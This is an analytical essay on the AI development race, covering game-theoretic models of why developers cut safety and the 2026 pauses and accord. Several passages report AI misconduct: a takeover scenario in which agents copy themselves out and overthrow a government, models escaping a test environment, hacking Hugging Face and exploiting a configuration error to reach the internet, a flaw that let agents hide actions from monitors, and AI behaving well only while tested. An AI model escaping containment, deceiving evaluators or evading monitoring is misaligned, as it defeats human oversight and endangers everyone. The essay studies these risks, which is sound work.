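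*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario in which the company that wins the AI race falls under the effective control of the swarm of AI agents it built. The agents then copy themselves to outside computers, take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the American government.

There are also good reasons to think developers can keep control. Unlike an employer with staff, they can put a model through thousands of staged tests, examine its internal workings, retrain it and shut down copies that misbehave. Christiano himself expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, but hopes AI will find a solution as it improves.

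AI already does a large share of the leading developers' work and has not taken over any of them, which shows that present methods can manage useful systems. This is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Experts still disagree, and nobody can yet check estimates like Christiano's against experience.

### What the first developer can expect to keep

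Suppose a company is sure to be first with an AI powerful enough for world domination. It has a 70 per cent chance of controlling the AI, in line with the rough figure implied by Christiano's estimates. If it does keep control, there is an even chance that its government takes over. (That second number is invented.)

| Who ends up with the advantage | Chance |
|---|---|
| The company | 35% |
| Its government, or a group within it | 35% |
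| The AI | 30% |

The company's expected prize is about a third of what the winner-take-all premise implies. If the company had only an even chance of finishing first, it would be about a sixth. These figures also count losing control of the AI as winning nothing, though it could kill the company's owners and staff.

The discount depends on what the decision-maker wants. An investor might receive compensation if the government seized the company. An executive who mainly wanted her country to win might not mind the seizure, unless a small group then used the AI to rule the country. If humans lost control of the AI, it would be a disaster for both.

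The risk that the government or the AI itself takes the developer's advantage grows with the size of that advantage. An AI that only won its developer a bigger share of the market would give the government little reason to seize it, and would probably be too weak to overthrow anyone. As AI approaches the power needed for world domination, seizure and loss of control both become greater threats, so the advantage the developer can expect to keep grows more slowly than the potential advantage and may even shrink.

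Coming second would still be dangerous. The follower would suffer if a rival lost control of its AI, and might be at the rival's mercy if the rival kept control. The risk of losing control therefore weakens the case for racing out of ambition much more than the case for racing out of fear.

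## How the size of the prize changes the incentive to cut safety

Whether developers race out of ambition to come first or fear of coming second, their incentive to cut safety depends on how much better first place is than second. The bigger that difference, the more risk of catastrophe a developer will accept to win.

### A choice between caution and haste

Suppose first place is worth 1 to a developer, second place is worth *s*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The developer has two options.

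| Option | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 5% | 40% |
| Haste | 15% | 60% |

Cutting safety might raise a developer's chance of finishing first from 40% to 60% and its risk of disaster from 5% to 15%. If first place is worth 1, second place is worth *s*, and disaster is worth nothing, the expected value of haste is 0.85(0.6 + 0.4*s*) and that of caution is 0.95(0.4 + 0.6*s*). When second place is worth nothing, haste is better, by 0.51 to 0.38, even though it triples the risk. When second place is worth as much as first, caution is better, by 0.95 to 0.85. The two are equal when *s* is about 0.57, so a developer who rejects the winner-take-all premise and believes second place is worth half as much as first still has good reason to hurry.

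The answer also depends on how much rushing improves a developer's chance of finishing first. If it raised that chance only from 40 to 45 per cent, the developer would benefit only if second place were worth less than about 2 per cent as much as first.

The example greatly simplifies by assuming that the developer's choice alone sets the risk, whoever wins. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, haste is the better choice when *s* is below about 0.68 against a rival whose AI carries a 5 per cent risk, and below about 0.76 against one whose AI carries a 15 per cent risk. The threshold rises with the rival's risk because caution benefits a developer less when a careless rival might win anyway.

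### How much a team minds losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every team faces this choice at once. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance that this AI works properly equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

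A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of second place, *s* in the earlier example, is therefore 1 − *e*.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, each of *n* teams settles on a safety level of μ/(*en*), or on complete safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

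| Value of a rival's success | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 20% |

Once a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, the danger disappears if there are two teams but falls by only a quarter if there are five.

The danger also falls as skill becomes more important. If μ is 2, two bitter enemies both choose complete safety because reducing safety is very unlikely to change who wins.

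Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's skill. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both teams' skill levels are public. When skill levels are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is very dangerous.

This result depends on assuming that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes that assumption by adding a measure of how decisive a small lead is. For most of the values tested, more decisive races were at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, and enmity did more harm in them. In less decisive races, publishing everyone's capabilities often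 made the race safer, since developers who learn that they are far apart have less reason to compete. A valuable prize is therefore most dangerous when a small gain in speed is likely to win it.

### Gan's model of racing laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the value of the prize and the decisiveness of the race in one formula. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

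Each of *N* laboratories chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower laboratory knows more about safety by the time it reaches a given level of capability, which lowers the danger. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys them all. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π.

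Laboratory *n* wins the prize with probability

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N))

Here T_n is the number of months laboratory *n* takes to complete the takeoff, and κ measures how much finishing early matters. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is 0, every laboratory has the same chance of winning the prize, and if κ is very large, the first to finish almost always wins. Gan sets κ at 0.075. A laboratory with a one-year lead over two others then has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

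Now suppose that one more month of delay by every laboratory would lower the total hazard of the takeoff by *V*. If one laboratory delays alone, the hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, because its rivals' AI is as dangerous as before. The delay costs that laboratory *r*, its monthly discount rate, for receiving its money later. It also costs κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in lower odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for accepting the delay:

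V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle, the least that a month of delay must be worth to justify waiting. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a π of 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If a common rule set the same pace for everyone, it would be only *r*, or 0.25 per cent, because nobody would lose ground by waiting. In Gan's baseline, a month of delay is worth more when laboratories move faster, so a higher hurdle leads to a faster race.

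The table shows what happens when Gan changes κ and leaves everything else alone.

| How decisive arriving first is | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | none | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | × 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | × 2.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
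| Twice the baseline | × 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Doubling κ adds only six percentage points, because the laboratories run out of compute to move into research. Under a common rule, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

Changing the size of the prize has much the same effect, because the hurdle depends on κ multiplied by π. In the baseline, the winner gets 4*B* and each loser gets *B*, so losing is worth a quarter as much as winning. If losing were worth half as much as winning, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. If it were worth a tenth as much, the chance would rise to 81 per cent. In this model, the chance of catastrophe can therefore be near its maximum even when the race isn't close to winner-take-all.

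### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The baseline figure of 75 per cent is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the 18-month takeoff and the three companies. He also took from it a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if the government capped each company's risk, and fitted the productivity of safety research to that figure.

He assumed the discount rate, the prize's share of the industry's value, and a six-month doubling time for compute. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The baseline is therefore not evidence that real laboratories hurry because of the prize. The model is more useful for showing how the danger would change if the prize became smaller or speed mattered less.

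Even within the model, it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize, because the answer depends on the order in which Gan makes the changes. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91 per cent of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the hazard that its own speed adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

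If that chance is below about 12 per cent, laboratories in the model spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize for speed, because they are impatient for the ordinary business value. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates didn't assume a takeoff at full speed. Developers who share that view might hurry regardless of how much second place is worth.

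In the model, one laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent.

Complete openness works much better. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also make every other laboratory's AI more capable, so each would face the full danger created by its own speed. Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research secret, and what they publish helps foreign rivals. Still, the result suggests that when copying makes a lead less valuable, developers have less reason to cut safety.

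### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies that develop AI or make chips put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

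Gan concludes that in his model the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Audits could reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the companies would also race harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute and leaving nothing for customers. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

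This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's structure, in which the share of compute spent on research determines a laboratory's speed and the accord doesn't limit that share. The model omits the delay that an auditor's warnings could cause by holding up a new AI system, and Gan accepts that he can't say how well the oversight will work. His claim about the incentive is better supported, because nothing in the accord reduces what a laboratory loses by coming second.

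### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Gan gets a similar result, with the chance of catastrophe rising from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. In his baseline, each new laboratory brings its own compute, so the two models lead to the same conclusion from different assumptions. Having several strong developers makes a decisive advantage less likely for any one of them, but it may also make them more careless if they still believe the prize is large.

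Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size beyond which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This could be why some heads of AI companies spend billions on the technology they warn about while calling for regulation, which could leave every firm better off if it bound them all.

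The critical size also matters for policies that limit compute. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. The model therefore gives some support to having fewer, better-funded developers, though that would also concentrate power.

### When rivals would stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms in this position would go before they stopped.

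In one model, better technology raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but each advance also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops can't start again. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where it would choose to stop even if it expected its rival's technology to stay where it was.

Firms may tolerate a higher rate of disaster before stopping when being ahead is more valuable. In one example, β is the rate at which better technology enlarges the prize, and γ measures how strongly a firm's share of the prize depends on being ahead. The firms stop by the time the rate of disaster reaches β + γ/2. If β is 0.3 and being ahead brings no extra share (γ = 0), they stop when the rate reaches 0.3. If β is still 0.3 but γ is 1, they may continue until it reaches 0.8.

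Mutual restraint can break down if firms are unsure what their rivals are doing or will do. When a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks the other is likely to be too reckless to ever stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper, allow firms to pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster when the firms race ahead of safety research:

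- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms can't keep to a safe pace indefinitely, because either would gain by racing.
- If the risk is between (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria. What each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.
- If the risk is above (1 − *g*)*a*, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

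With *a* at 2, *b* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If fiercer competition raises *b* to 1.5, the lower threshold falls to 0.25 and the upper one stays at 1. This widens the range of risks in which restraint is possible, because two firms that race together take more profit from each other, but it does not rule out racing. The result is an exception to the general pattern that a greater advantage from being ahead leads to more haste, and it applies only if firms can observe each other and respond.

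Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep their models secret. A firm that uses a model internally for months without its rival knowing can build a large lead before the rival reacts. For much of the middle range of prize sizes, restraint then survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. This is a practical problem, because leading developers already use new models for months before releasing them.

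### Sharing the prize

If a large gap between first and second place makes developers rush, one remedy is to promise the loser a share of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how large that share would have to be.

Let *P* be the value of a working AGI, *q* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each side, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are:

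- Going first: (1 − *S*)*qP* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- Going second: *SqP* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The loss from a disaster, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. A developer prefers to go first whenever *P* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and the loser gets nothing. Each side then wants to deploy first if the AGI is worth more than 12.5. But with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, deployment has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 262.5. The paper calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where both sides rush to deploy something that they expect to leave them worse off. Making the disaster ten times as bad raises the top of the region to about 2,500 but leaves the bottom at 12.5, so it doesn't deter either side from deploying.

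Splitting the prize equally would remove any reason to go first, but giving the loser a smaller share has little effect. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the point at which developers rush rises only from 12.5 to 25. In this example, the loser would need about 49 per cent of the prize to close the region.

In the suicide region, holding back becomes the better option only once second place is worth about 95 per cent of first. The threshold was lower in the earlier choice between caution and haste, at 57 per cent, because a cautious developer made the world safer. Holding back in the suicide region does not make the world safer, because the rival immediately deploys an AGI that is just as dangerous.

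That assumption is too pessimistic if the follower is months behind, since waiting would then give both sides more time for safety research. It also leaves out the possibility that one side's restraint persuades the other to wait, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But it reasonably describes two developers who are equally advanced and each convinced that the other is about to deploy.

The paper suggests sharing the prize through a "windfall clause", a binding agreement to redistribute profits from AGI. It also proposes requiring developers to post collateral, which they would lose if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. The paper concedes that the ideal collateral, twice the cost of global ruin, is more than anyone could pay.

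A promise to share the prize is easiest to believe when the prize is commercial, because courts and tax authorities can enforce it. If the prize is world domination, nobody could force the winner to share. Such promises would therefore be least reliable when the winner-take-all premise is closest to the truth.

### Acting on a mistaken belief about the prize

Developers decide how cautious to be based on how much they think the prize is worth. If they wrongly believe that the winner takes all, they will cut safety as much as if it were true.

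Suppose that second place is worth 0.7, but the developer in the first example believes it is worth 0.2. The developer calculates a score of 0.58 for haste and 0.49 for caution, so it chooses haste. The true scores are 0.75 for haste and 0.78 for caution. Its choice makes it worse off and adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk of a catastrophe.

One developer's mistake about the size of the prize can also change the best choice for a rival that values it correctly. In the version where only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, a developer that correctly values second place at 0.72 should be cautious if its rival is cautious and hurry if its rival hurries. If the rival hurries because it overestimates the prize, the developer with the correct estimate will hurry too.

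Powerful people have expressed such beliefs. Emery and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". They also point to the Manhattan Project, in which some physicists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The United States pressed ahead partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made. According to a book by Daniel Ellsberg that they cite, the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. An exaggerated fear of a rival can evidently make people accept risks, and they may continue to do so after the rival is no longer a threat.

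A developer that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has a reason to go first, whatever the size of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to *D*, the loss from a disaster, multiplied by the supposed difference in safety. If *D* is 1,000, a developer that thinks its AI is five percentage points safer gains an extra 50 from going first. That is five times the cost of deployment in the earlier example, so the developer would race even for a prize worth nothing. Both rivals can reason this way, although at most one can be right about whose AI is safer.

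If developers overestimate the prize, convincing them that it is smaller could slow them down without a treaty or new law. But it would do little to slow developers who think the risk is small, or who are racing mainly because they don't trust their rivals to develop AI safely.

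## Whether a lead can be spent on safety

Some people who favour racing take the risk of catastrophe seriously. They want a responsible developer or country to get ahead, then slow down when AI becomes dangerous and use the time its lead gives it to make the technology safe.

### Racing first and slowing down later

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of that lead to do extra work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) during the most dangerous period. He doubts that a treaty could provide the time for this work.

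In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), applies a milder version of the argument to his company. He writes that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to succeed commercially while building carefully, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too. By September 2026, Amodei thought this was no longer enough and called for slower progress.

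Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons why its supporters would wait until late in the race to slow down. Researchers need powerful models to study, because findings about weaker ones may not apply to them. Powerful models can also do safety research themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If agents are as useful for safety research, a month's pause now would produce much more of that research than it would have a few years ago.

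A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work needs the lead to last as long as that work takes. It must also recognise the dangerous stage before passing it, and be willing to stop while its rivals catch up.

### Why racing may add no time

Suppose the leader will reach the dangerous stage in 24 months and the follower in 28. If the leader pauses there until the follower arrives, safety researchers have 28 months. If the leader rushes and arrives in month 20, researchers still have 28 months, because the follower's arrival ends the pause, but they spend eight of those months with the most advanced AI instead of four. Rushing therefore helps only if a month of safety research is more useful with that AI than without it.

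Racing may also speed up the follower, which can copy the leader's better models or spend more because it is alarmed. If both developers move 20 per cent faster, the leader arrives in month 20 and the follower in month 23. The lead shrinks from 4 months to 3.3, and safety researchers lose almost five months overall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

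### How long a pause could last

Most estimates in 2026 put Chinese developers between four and nine months behind. If followers keep up their pace, a developer with a four-month lead can pause for at most four months before they catch up.

But followers who copy the leader slow down when it stops, as in Gan's model. The table applies that model to a four-month lead, with different assumptions about how much of the follower's progress was coming from copying when the leader stopped. In the last column, the leader also prevents all copying of its existing work.

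| Share of progress from copying | Months to catch up if copying continues | Months to catch up if all copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 8 |
| 80% | 8 | 20 |

The last column is probably out of reach for a leader whose models are already on sale. The correction also works only if all the leading developers stop together. If OpenAI paused alone, Chinese companies could copy Anthropic and Google instead, and OpenAI's American competitors would overtake it before Chinese companies did. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single company could therefore pause for much less time than the American companies could together.

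Whether even their combined lead is long enough depends on how long the safety work takes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. If he is right, no lead that anyone has measured would be long enough. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could probably reduce the risk that far. Little evidence can settle this, because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence. Developers can still use a pause of weeks to fix particular faults, as they did several times in 2026.

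### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitored.

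OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed without internet access.

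OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's assurance that no incident had prompted the decision.

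OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, about 9 per cent of a four-month lead. Anthropic's delay would use up about a third of such a lead if all its progress stopped, but the company can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

There is no clear sign that the September pause weakened OpenAI's position. The company was already behind Anthropic in revenue. *OpenAI 的中场战事* (爱范儿, 2026), which summarises an August TIME cover story, reports that Sam Altman had admitted to falling short of OpenAI's plans in both products and pretraining research. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 62 per cent of Anthropic's in both the summer and October. The share of American businesses in Ramp's data that paid OpenAI rose slightly over roughly the same period.

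A less favourable sign is that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at $50 billion for two months by early December, according to Sharp's (2026) investment newsletter piece, *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*. The training pause probably didn't cause this, since customers could still use existing models, but the delayed release and falling prices might each have contributed.

A loss of 11 days would be too small to detect, since a tiny change in a model's score can shift its estimated lag by more than six weeks. OpenAI's experience shows that a leading developer can stop briefly without obvious harm, but it is poor evidence about a pause of several months.

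### Recognising when to stop

Developers can disagree about whether the dangerous stage has arrived. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but outsiders had no agreed test to check this.

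A developer can also miss a warning. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI had a tool for monitoring its models' reasoning before the July incident but had not switched it on because it underestimated what the models could do. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

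Both of OpenAI's pauses came after a model had got out. Waiting for a failure is a reasonable way to find faults in systems that people can still contain, but a poor way to learn at what point containment will fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would produce a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls the full safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to foresee.

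Even a developer that recognises the danger may restart too soon. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length of pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. A long pause could be very expensive for OpenAI because it has committed to pay for so much computing. Some commercial pressure favours pausing, though, because developers need to keep their researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Freedman argued that more researchers would have left if it had not paused.

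### The careless rival

A developer can doubt that being first would give anyone a decisive advantage and still have a good reason to hurry. If a less careful rival reaches the dangerous stage first, its mistakes could harm everyone. Its practices might also become the standard that customers accept and governments write into law. A hostile country with somewhat better AI could also do a lot of damage, even if it couldn't dominate the world.

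Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival's has a 15 per cent chance, and only the first to arrive matters. If the careful developer has a 40 per cent chance of arriving first, the total risk is 11 per cent (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15). Raising that chance to 60 per cent without cutting safety would lower the total to 9 per cent.

Hurrying usually means cutting safety. In this example, the total risk rises if the careful developer's risk goes above about 8.3 per cent. If the rival hurries in response and its risk rises from 15 to 20 per cent, the careful developer can't add any risk of its own without making everyone less safe. The argument therefore justifies a modest effort to stay ahead of a much more careless rival, but not much loss of care.

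It also assumes that the second AI can do no harm. If two projects each have an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 51 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if only one project goes ahead. A developer that joins the race to protect the world from its rival would add 21 percentage points to the risk. It might do more good by sharing its safety methods with the rival, since the rival would also suffer in a catastrophe.

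### Slowing down if others do

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer to pause if every competitor did. That preference fits a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates when the AI race would be a stag hunt. Let winning with a safe AI be worth *W*, losing to a rival's safe AI −*W*, a catastrophe −*D*, and mutual restraint 0. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*.

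If the rival holds back, racing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 per cent makes restraint the better choice. If the two are equally large, the risk must exceed 50 per cent. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

Given this result, a developer has no reason to betray a rival who is sure to hold back, but may still fear one who might race. If the rival races and each side has an equal chance of winning, joining in is worth −*qD*, and holding back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* less than that. A developer who can't check what the rival is doing may therefore race even when the risk is high.

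Better monitoring helps firms agree to stop, though a small improvement may not. Fudenberg and Koh find that each firm would like to stop second, once it has proof that the other has stopped. Somewhat faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for that proof, so it can undermine an agreement to stop immediately. Very fast detection makes such an agreement possible again.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits this picture of rivals that are willing to slow down but don't coordinate. In June, Anthropic called for a global pause (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September, Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down later in the year, but at different times and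 on their own terms. By November, Amodei was writing that a pause in AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

Dario Amodei now wants legal limits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law could slow every American developer at once. But in the AI Futures Project's worked example, even a government cap on each company's risk leaves a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

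Lifland wants to go further. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He would also try to slow China down.

Pausing early uses up the lead before the most dangerous stage. If China kept working during four months of failed talks, the United States might have little time left for safety work later. Supporters of racing would save the lead for that stage, but the United States might then reach it with a rival that had been given no reason to slow down.
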